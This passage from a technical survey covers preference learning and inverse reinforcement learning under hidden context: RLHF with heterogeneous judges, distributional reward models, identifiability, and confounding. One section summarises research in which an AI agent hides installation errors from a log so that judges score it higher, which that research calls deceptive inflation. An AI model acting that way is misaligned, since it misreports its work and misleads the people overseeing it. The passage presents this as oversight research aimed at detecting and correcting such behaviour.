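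Some checks can rule out part of this range. The most useful is to predict decisions that were not used to estimate z. After the first driver's four turns, the two-context model in the junction example predicts that the next turn will be left with probability 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 72%. Such predictions will be better than those of a model without z if the context is real and lasting, but not if z only fits random errors. In intensive care, an analyst could estimate z from the first day of each stay and predict the treatments on the second. The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller than the 26 points in the table, but it would be a gain in predicting new decisions. As with the blood-pressure records, this check cannot distinguish a lasting fact about the patient from a lasting habit of the doctor.

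The analyst can also use held-out decisions to set the penalty on z, by trying several strengths and keeping the one that predicts those decisions best. If the penalty is too weak, z fits every accidental choice, and if it is too strong, the model reduces to ordinary IRL. It also helps to simulate demonstrators who have no hidden knowledge and choose at random from the first phase's policy. Running the method on their trajectories shows how large z becomes when there are only errors to explain. A value of 5.63 would be much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge if these demonstrators produced 2 than if they produced 5.

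An analyst can also test the method by hiding a context that the record contains. If the analyst deletes the column for kidney function, for example, and the estimated z then separates patients with good kidney function from those with poor function, the method can find contexts of that kind. In the navigation tasks, the estimated zₙ fell into two groups when there were two hidden contexts and four when there were four. Success with a known context does not guarantee success with an unknown one, especially if the unknown one matters less or affects fewer decisions, but failure would be a good reason not to trust z on that dataset.

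An analyst can also use large values of z to decide where to look. In the cancer simulator, ordinary IRL given only the time made most of its mistakes around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appeared near those months. In hospital records, an analyst could sample the hours with the largest perturbations and read the clinical notes for them. The notes may mention a bedside observation that explains the treatment, show that one doctor always treats this way, or record that the team changed the treatment an hour later because it had been a mistake.

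## Learning from comparisons when the judge's context is hidden

Much of the preference learning behind language models uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal response. But comparisons, like demonstrations, can have missing context. The record may omit what the judge valued, and the judge may not have known what really happened.

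In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r, to many such comparisons. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model usually connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the softmax model with two options, so only differences between scores can be learned from comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, doesn't train a separate reward model but relies on the same assumption about choices.

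### When judges want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value essay tips at 1 and information about the grant at 0. The other 20% value the tips at 0 and the grant information at 20. If everyone picks the response they prefer, the tips win 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores them ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 above the grant information. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, even though the grant information is worth an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 per user and the tips are worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

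*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the fitted scores as those of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's combined answers. It measures how much is lost by serving this user as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility achieved, which here is 4/0.8 = 5.

Collecting more comparisons does not help. If the low-income students valued the grant information at 2 instead of 20, every comparison would come out the same, but the tips would now have the higher average utility, 0.8 against 0.4 for the grant information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

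What the fitted scores do recover is a ranking by Borda count, named after a voting rule:

BC(A) = average over alternatives B of P(A beats B).

If the hidden context only adds similar random noise to every option, this ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise the two can differ, and the result also depends on which alternatives the judges see.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same problem. In one example, half the users value responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average. With A and B shown equally often, DPO ranks B highest if C makes up 2% of the alternatives shown, but ranks A highest if C makes up 4%. Showing C more often favours A because A beats C in 57% of comparisons, while B beats C in only 52%.

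A compromise that nobody likes much can also win most comparisons. Suppose one third of users want long summaries, one third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. With the utilities Shirali and colleagues chose, medium summaries have the lowest average utility but beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

Whether average utility is the right standard is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count gives extreme values less weight. Shirali and colleagues favour the average because each person's scores are known only up to a constant, and rules such as maximising the lowest score would depend on that constant. But averaging also requires a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model sets that unit by how inconsistently each person chooses, so someone who answers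 consistently counts for more than someone who cares just as much but answers less consistently.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that developers who know which judge gave each answer can weight the answers so that RLHF recovers any chosen weighting of the judges' preferences, whereas anonymous answers allow at most one result. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each comparison with another by the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

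### Learning a range of scores

Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number, to represent how much its value varies with the hidden context. In the simpler of Siththaranjan and colleagues' two versions, each response has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, A wins 92% of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

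A developer can then choose responses cautiously by comparing a low percentile of each distribution instead of the mean. For example, a response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1st percentile of about −1.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −0.2. A developer comparing 1st percentiles would choose the second response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which judges chose the more helpful and honest response for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The reward model had no information about which criterion the judge had used. They then gave it pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

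| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

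The improvement comes from the cautious rule. Without it, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Compared with the standard model, the cautious categorical version cut that rate by almost half but lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The lower share for the combined data indicates that something was missing, but not what, because a wide distribution may reflect conflicting instructions, conflicting values or careless judges.

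### What a split vote can mean

Unlimited anonymous comparisons show how often one response in each pair beats the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls these probabilities the conditional preference distribution and examines when a Bradley-Terry model can represent them. The model often cannot represent them. For example, if three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, and no single set of scores fits all three results.

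Even a model that fits the judges' choices perfectly does not show why they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of responses on which judges split evenly. The judges might all be choosing at random, half might always prefer A and half always prefer B, or none might have a preference but all have to pick one. If the split is 70–30 in favor of A, as many as 60% of the judges could have no preference. If those judges split evenly and the other 40% preferred A, A would get 40 + 30 = 70% of the votes.

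Asking the same judge twice separates lasting disagreement from chance, as repeated treatment decisions did for the doctors. Saravanan and colleagues score each vote +1 or −1 and define τ as the variance between judges' average votes. Then

τ/2 = P(two different judges disagree) − P(one judge disagrees with their own earlier answer).

In the even split, two different judges disagree half the time. If judges choose at random, they also contradict themselves half the time, so τ is 0. If each judge always makes the same choice, τ is 1. Adding a "no preference" option shows how many judges would rather not choose, which repeating the question alone cannot show.

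Saravanan and colleagues tested these measures in simulations where the right response to disagreement was to average it out, to personalise, or to ask for more information. Anonymous votes alone identified the right response about as often as guessing. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three responses. However, the simulated judges answered independently each time, but a real judge who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

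Rankings of three or more responses are another way to link a judge's choices. Suppose half of users rank summaries short-medium-long and half rank them long-medium-short. Users then split evenly on every pair, but they would also do so if half ranked the summaries medium-short-long and half long-short-medium. Medium is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second, and only the full rankings show this difference.

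*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify judges' hidden types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes the case for three-way or richer answers. It covers methods that use expectation-maximization to sort judges into types. As with the drivers at the junctions, this sorting works only if the learner has enough choices from each judge.

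### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge may also reward the wrong thing by mistake. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and the judges approved.

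Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model judges who score what they believe happened. If o is what the judge observed, s is a possible sequence of events and G(s) is its true value to the judge, then the judge's score is

score(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s),

where B(s | o) is the probability the judge gives to s after seeing o. The judge compares these scores according to the Bradley-Terry model. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, so it trains the AI system to do whatever leads to the best-looking observations.

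In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −8, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts fail. Successes look the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, and the log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the agent never tried. The table shows each option's true average value and its apparent value to judges who think an empty log means a hidden failure 10% or 90% of the time.

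| What the agent does | True value | Judge suspects 10% | Judge suspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, hides errors | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.8 | −7.2 |

Hiding errors looks best to any judge whose suspicion is below 62.5%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than the best policy because the judge overestimates it more. A judge who knew that this agent always hides errors would not be fooled, because they would be certain that an empty log meant a failure, and the apparent value would fall to the true value of 1.

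Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that proves it worked. The log annoys the user, so a success with it is worth 8 instead of 10. A judge will still score the log higher than silence if they think silence means success less than 80% of the time and that the agent did nothing otherwise. The agent then learns to waste the user's time to make a good impression, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. They prove that when what the judge sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

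A learner that knows B can correct for the judge's mistakes but may still be unable to recover G. In the first example, suppose that whenever a log shows a success, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance the agent was hiding errors. If successes are worth 10 either way, the judge scores the log at 10. The score is the same if successes are worth 100 when the agent was hiding errors and 0 when it was not. Comparisons between logs therefore cannot distinguish these two versions of G, and a learner that chooses the second will teach the agent to hide errors.

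In general, the judge's choices determine the value of every sequence of events, up to a constant, exactly when every change in the rewards that alters any of those values also alters at least one of the judge's scores. The second example meets this condition because adding up rewards for separate states cannot produce the only change in values that would leave all the scores the same.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated judges, using two sets of beliefs for each. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the choices did not determine the rewards, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when the choices determine the rewards, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred values.

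### Modelling what judges notice

People rarely assign probabilities to entire sequences of events. Lang and Forré instead describe a judge's belief by how strongly each feature in a list seems to be present. The judge's score is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by its apparent strength.

For example, suppose valid code is worth 5 to the judge and a security vulnerability −8. The judge misses the vulnerability in one block of valid code and scores it 5. If that is the only vulnerable block, a learner can't tell from the scores what the judge thinks of vulnerabilities, and even a reward function that favours them would fit. Now the judge sees another valid block, notices its vulnerability and scores it −3. A learner that knows what the judge noticed in each block can work out that a vulnerability is worth −3 − 5 = −8, and can correct the first block's score to −3.

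If the judge's beliefs together cover all the relevant combinations of features, the learner can infer the value of everything that could happen, even with no prior restrictions on the feature values. Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a broader model instead of the judge's exact list of features, as long as it can represent every set of values and scores the true model could produce. But a broader model can leave more possibilities open, and the inference is guaranteed only if the judge's scores rule out all but one. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this. Someone would still have to find out which vulnerabilities the judge misses, which is hardest where people need the most help judging AI work.

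### When the answer is not a preference

Both kinds of model assume that the judge has a preference to express. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is often false for questions about values. Survey researchers have long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate.

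Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent raters' judgements were skewed in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and changed average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the same number of raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, so 18.6% overstates the effect of inconsistency. The reversals also don't show whether the original or the new majority was right.

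A person's answers can change even when their values are stable. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short stretches of play in a driving game whose rewards the researchers had fixed. One stretch might earn more points by its end, while the other showed better decisions. Training people to judge by one standard or the other changed their choices, and in some settings so did rewording the question. Because the rewards stayed the same, a learner that assumed people were answering a different question would infer the wrong rewards. The result does not show that people's values outside a game are equally stable.

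Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements of clear differences in quality reflect stable preferences, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. Their argument is therefore a reason to test answers before modelling them, particularly answers to contested questions, but it does not rule out learning from comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that long exposure to distressing material at work could also change which responses raters prefer, and they propose ways to test this. If strained raters choose a comforting response 70% of the time and rested ones choose it 50% of the time, a workforce that is half strained will choose it 60% of the time, and collecting more answers will not change that rate.

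### What a data collector should record

Suppose 70% of judges choose a program with a bug over one that works. They may not care about the bug, may not have noticed it, or may have had no preference and picked the first program shown. The votes are the same in each case, but additional records can help distinguish these explanations.

| Possible explanation | What to record | What would support it |
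|---|---|---|
| Judges want different things | An anonymous ID for each judge, with repeated choices and rankings | Judges agree with themselves but not with each other |
| Judges missed something | Exactly what each judge saw, and new choices after a sample of them see everything | Choices change once judges know the missing facts |
| Judges have no preference | "No preference" answers, and repeats in a later session | Judges choose this option, or contradict themselves later |
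| The question shaped the answer | The wording and order, both assigned at random | Choices change with the wording or order |
| Judges interpret "better" differently | Written reasons, and several questions about each quality | Consistent judges give different reasons |
| Working conditions affected judges | Time on task, breaks and earlier material | Choices change over a shift or after distressing material |

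Consistent answers rule out only some of these explanations. A judge who always misses the same bug will give the same answer each time, and so will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring". Repeated comparisons should also come late enough that judges have forgotten their first answers.

The collector should also record how often each response appeared and against which alternatives, because the Borda ranking depends on both. Most of the other checks take extra time, but the collector can run them on part of the dataset. Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting repeats on a small subset and ordinary votes on the rest. For the buggy program, the collector could point out the bug to a few dozen judges and ask them to choose again. If most of them switch, their original votes depended on missing the bug, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn to favour bugs that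 people don't notice.

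## Testing whether the data can settle the preferences

A preference is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. An analyst can often check this before collecting any data by looking for a second set of preferences that would lead to exactly the same behaviour. Collecting more ordinary votes from judges makes the existing measurements more precise, but some questions about what people want remain open however many votes are collected. Pointing out a bug to the judges gives the learner a new kind of evidence.

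### Different rewards, same behaviour

The easiest case is an MDP in which the demonstrator and the learner both see the state. Suppose a traveller moves between two islands, north and south, and each day either stays or takes the ferry across. Nine numbers describe this MDP: four rewards (two actions on each island), four probabilities that an action leads to the other island, and a discount factor. The learner can observe only two numbers about the traveller's choices: how often they take the ferry from each island.

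As Rawat and Rust explain, under the softmax model these frequencies fix only the differences between action values:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Even this requires the learner to know how noisy the choices are, because a traveller with twice the noise and values twice as large would behave the same way.

Economists often assume that they know the discount factor, and they estimate the transition probabilities from the data. That still leaves four unknown rewards and two frequencies. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

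R_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

This is called reward shaping, and it doesn't change the traveller's choices. The traveller gains γh(s′) on entering state s′ and loses h(s′) one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to γh(s′), so the two amounts cancel. The only term left is −h for the starting state, which no action can affect.

For example, suppose a day on the north island is worth 0, a day on the south island is worth 2, a ferry trip in either direction is worth −1, and γ is 0.9. Under the softmax model, the traveller then leaves the north on 82% of days and the south on 0.4%. Setting h to 20 for the south and 0 for the north gives the second row of the table. The third row sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed frequency. Rawat and Rust point out that this choice fits any behaviour perfectly.

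| Reward | Stay north | Ferry south | Stay south | Ferry north | Leaves the north | Boards there after the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 82% | 27% |
| Shaped | 0 | 17 | 0 | −21 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Log of frequencies | −1.72 | −0.20 | −0.004 | −5.53 | 82% | 82% |

In the last column, passengers pay the fare, but a fault makes the ferry always turn back to the island it left. The traveller knows this. Under the true reward, the traveller mostly stops boarding. Under the shaped reward, the traveller values the ride south for its own sake and takes it every day. Under the third reward, the traveller likes doing what they usually do.

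As with the doctors' choices, we can interpret the softmax as meaning that the 27% who still board are making a mistake or that they have a private reason. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with suitably matched noise, no record of states and actions is enough to distinguish these two interpretations.

A learner can choose among the rewards by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. The two frequencies then determine the two remaining rewards. But a wrong anchor fits the data just as well as a right one. For example, a learner who assumes that staying put is worth 0 on both islands will arrive at exactly the shaped reward in the table.

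An anchor is easier to defend when it follows from the situation being studied. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any point, so Lee and colleagues set the value of stopping and of everything after it to 0. This let them separate a reader's enjoyment of an episode from the wish to find out what happens next.

Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained one network for the reward and a second for the shaping term h. They proved that the first network recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy trained by ordinary imitation failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl when trained with the reward from the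 two-network method. The proof would not cover the traveller, because the fare depends on the action.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

So far, the learner has known what the traveller expects each action to do. Suppose instead that someone decides every morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs 1. The person thinks it will rain with probability p, and getting wet would cost L. Under the softmax model,

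log(P(carry) / P(leave)) = pL − 1.

Suppose one person thinks rain has a probability of 0.1 and assigns getting wet a loss of 20, while another thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 and assigns getting wet a loss of 4. Both have pL = 2, so both carry the umbrella on 73% of days, and watching them for years would not reveal which is which. A method that infers goals and beliefs together can assign a probability to each explanation, but the odds between these two will always equal the learner's prior odds.

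Economists often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. If it rains on 30% of days, an analyst who makes this assumption will calculate that both people assign a penalty of 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 to getting wet. That is a third of the first person's true penalty and well above the second's.

Now suppose both people hear a forecast of 0.3 and believe it. For the first person, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 more than leaving it, and for the second it is worth 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 more. The first carries it about 99% of the time and the second about 55%. The forecast lets us tell them apart because it gives them the same belief, so the difference in how often they carry the umbrella must come from how much each dislikes getting wet.

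This works only if they accept the forecast. Someone who ignores it will still carry the umbrella 73% of the time, and the learner will again estimate the cost at 6.7. Someone who weights the forecast and their own opinion equally will end up in between. If the first person does this, their belief becomes 0.2 and they carry the umbrella 95% of the time, so the learner estimates the cost at 13.3 instead of 20.

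A second forecast can reveal how much the person trusts the first. Suppose the person gives forecast f a weight of w and their own belief a weight of 1 − w. The log odds of carrying the umbrella are then

wLf + (1 − w)pL − 1.

Two forecasts give the slope and intercept of this line. The choices made without any forecast give pL, which lets the learner find w from the intercept, then L from the slope, and then p. The learner still has to know how much the person dislikes carrying the umbrella and the amount of noise. It also needs a lot of data if the person almost always carries the umbrella, because rates of 99% and 99.7% are hard to tell apart over a few months.

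### Can simplicity separate preferences from planning?

In the umbrella example, the learner knows how the person turns beliefs and costs into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The learner is given the person's whole policy π, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and tries to split it into p and R.

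Without further assumptions, any reward is possible, because for every reward there is a planner that turns it into the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that has to act on such an inference. The theorem implies that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

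A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that several absurd explanations are among the simplest. For someone who carries an umbrella only on rainy mornings, they include

- a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
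- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

The proof starts with the shortest program that produces a planner and reward pair fitting the behaviour. A few more lines of code apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any one of these three pairs. So none of the three needs a program much longer than the shortest one.

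The same method reverses a person's preferences. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. A person who wants to stay dry and plans sensibly therefore behaves like one who wants to get wet and plans as badly as possible, and the second description is only two minus signs longer. Watching the person in more environments cannot distinguish the two descriptions, since the learner already knows the whole policy.

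These results show that the absurd pairs are simple, but not that the reasonable pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but leave this as a conjecture. One of their arguments concerns the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A reasonable pair has to specify that this is a bias, how strong it is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people's judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and sometimes change after they hear an argument.

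Critics have replied that the reasonable pair could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. People act as they do because they have goals and plan how to reach them, so perhaps every short program for their behaviour has to represent both the goals and the planning. Each absurd pair would then contain the reasonable one plus a few extra lines, which would make the reasonable pair the simplest. This conjecture is open and may be right, but the reasonable pair would still be simpler by only a small margin. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so two minus signs are modest evidence about whether someone wants to be dry or wet, and the choice of programming language could outweigh them.

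Critics also object that the argument proves too much, because someone could construct equally absurd pairs of the laws and initial conditions that physicists use to explain events. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if no data could ever distinguish two physical theories, people can use either one to make predictions. But an assistant's choice between two such preferences still matters, because acting on one would mean handing the person an umbrella and acting on the other would mean hiding it.

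Preference learning may still be possible despite this result, but Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that it requires some "normative assumptions", such as that people are at least weakly rational or that anchoring is a bias. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples would be enough for an algorithm to interpret psychology papers and novels, which contain much more information about what people want. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong considers anchoring, for instance, formally close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. In that case, the algorithm would go wrong as soon as it moved beyond the labelled examples.

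A commenter on the essay, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may leave the umbrella at home every morning and still say they ought to take it. If the same preferences underlie action and approval but the biases differ, a mismatch between the two is evidence about the biases. Assuming this is another normative assumption, and it fails for any bias that affects approval and action equally, but it is weaker than assuming a complete list of human biases.

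### When hidden context distorts the outcomes

Hidden confounders can also mislead the learner about what the demonstrator's actions achieve. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are at high risk, which the doctors can see but the record omits. Aggressive treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% for high-risk patients and from 80% to 90% for low-risk ones. The doctors give it to 90% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones.

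In the record, 45% of patients recover after aggressive treatment and 74% after standard treatment. Aggressive treatment looks harmful because the doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. A learner that treats this difference as the effect of treatment will also misjudge the doctors' preferences. They chose aggressive treatment for half of all patients, although it appeared to lower the chance of recovery by 29 percentage points, so a learner using the softmax model will infer that they value aggressive treatment in itself as much as a 29-point increase in the chance of recovery.

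More records of this kind would not correct the error. At another hospital, there might be no hidden factor, the doctors might choose treatments by coin toss, and the true recovery rates might be 45% and 74%. The two hospitals would produce identical records, but if everyone received aggressive treatment, 65% would recover at the first and 45% at the second.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, study this problem in a contextual MDP where the expert sees the context but the recorded data omit it. To predict how well a policy would do using only the recorded state, they use proxies, which are recorded variables that depend on the hidden context.

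Two proxies for risk are enough in the hospital example. Suppose the record includes yesterday's temperature, which was raised in 75% of high-risk and 25% of low-risk patients, and a blood test, which was abnormal in 80% and 20%. Only risk links these two variables to each other, to the treatment and to recovery. Among the patients who received aggressive treatment, the record shows the following.

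| Yesterday's temperature | Abnormal blood test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Normal | 65.0% | 52.5% |

Both columns vary only because the first group contains more high-risk patients. The recovery rate falls by about 0.83 points for each extra point of abnormal tests. In the hospital as a whole, 50% of tests are abnormal, 15 points lower than in the second row. Recovery should therefore be 15 × 0.83 = 12.5 points higher, or 65%. This is the correct recovery rate if everyone receives aggressive treatment, and the calculation doesn't use any patient's risk.

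With more than two values, the straight line becomes a matrix calculation. Write W for the first proxy and Y for the second:

P(recovery if everyone receives a) = P(recovery | W, a) P(Y | W, a)⁻¹ P(Y).

The inverse exists only if the distribution of Y differs enough across values of W. If temperature were unrelated to risk, both rows of the table would be the same, and two identical points do not determine a line. If the relationship were weak, small sampling errors would tilt the line a lot.

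Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use the previous and current recorded states as the proxies and apply a correction of this kind at every time step. They note that this cannot work if the context changes at random at each step, because the past then carries no information about it. Their invertibility condition is also too strict as written. In their simulated intensive-care unit, the patient has one of four recorded health states and one of two hidden risk levels, so the matrix has eight rows and four columns and cannot have an inverse. The idea could still work if the record contained further proxies that separate the two risk levels within each health state. In the simulation, the corrected policy earned about 1.4% more than one based on uncorrected averages.

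Their data also include the reward received at each step, which IRL data do not. Proxies can correct the learner's estimates of the treatments' effects, so that it no longer wrongly infers a preference for aggressive treatment. They still don't determine how much the doctors value recovery compared with side effects or cost, because different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same choices, as in the ferry and umbrella examples.

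### The cost of a wrong model of behaviour

If a learner assumes enough about the demonstrator, the data can determine a single reward, but that reward can be wrong if an assumption is wrong. Suppose the learner in the ferry example knows how the ferry works and has the correct anchors, 0 for staying in the north and 2 for staying in the south, but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when the true one is 0.9.

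The learner sees the traveller leave the north on 82% of days. A short-sighted person would have less reason to make this trip, since most of the benefit comes later. To explain the behaviour, the learner has to infer that the traveller enjoys the trip south, with a reward of 1.25 instead of −1, and dislikes the trip north more than they really do, with a reward of −3.25. The learner would then predict that 78% of travellers in the north still board the broken ferry, when the true figure is 27%.

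Even a small error in the discount factor distorts the inferred rewards. A learner that assumes 0.89 estimates the fare for the trip south at 0.74 instead of 1. In both cases, the inferred rewards compensate for the error and the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so no test of fit on the original data would reveal the mistake.

Errors about noise can do less damage. If the person's choices are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, and the learner fixes its anchors at 0, every inferred reward is half its true size. The best policy stays the same, but the learner will underestimate how much the person values outcomes in the model relative to something outside it, such as money.

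Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out a more basic problem with the softmax. Someone who followed it perfectly would need to know the exact value of every action to make mistakes at the right rate, which is an odd way to model a person with limited time and attention. Repeating the inference with different settings helps only if one of them is close to the truth.

### Working with a set of rewards

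When the evidence leaves several rewards possible, most methods return one of them and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set. Each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison, rules out some rewards, and the "feasible set" contains those that remain. The learner then considers what it wants the reward for. It chooses the option x whose loss is smallest in the worst case:

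minimise over x: max over R in the feasible set of Loss(R, x).

In the umbrella example, suppose the learner knows that pL = 2 and is sure that p lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the loss L from getting wet is between 4 and 20. An assistant has to decide whether to pack the umbrella on a day when a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.3. The benefit of packing it is between 0.2 and 5, so packing is right for every reward in the set, and the assistant doesn't need to know which one is true.

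If the forecast is 0.1, the benefit of packing the umbrella is between −0.6 and 1. Packing it is the more cautious choice, because that could lose at most 0.6, while leaving it could lose 1. If the assistant can choose at random, packing it with a probability of 62.5% limits the expected loss to 0.375. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. It is 0 with the first forecast and 0.375 with the second, although the evidence about the person's preferences is the same.

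If the task is to estimate the cost itself, the most cautious answer is 12, which can be wrong by up to 8. It would still be 12 if the only candidates were 4 and 20, so the most cautious answer can be a value that the cost cannot take.

Krishnamurthy also reports a set of rewards, for stopping problems, but Lazzati and Metelli add a measure of whether the set is good enough for a particular purpose. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how much better one policy is than another. The guarantee also depends on the behaviour model that produced the set. If the true reward is outside the set, as in the ferry example with the wrong discount factor, the actual outcome may be much worse than the worst case in the set. If the set contains every reward, as it does for Armstrong and Mindermann's learner, the worst case is too bad to be useful.

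### What extra evidence buys

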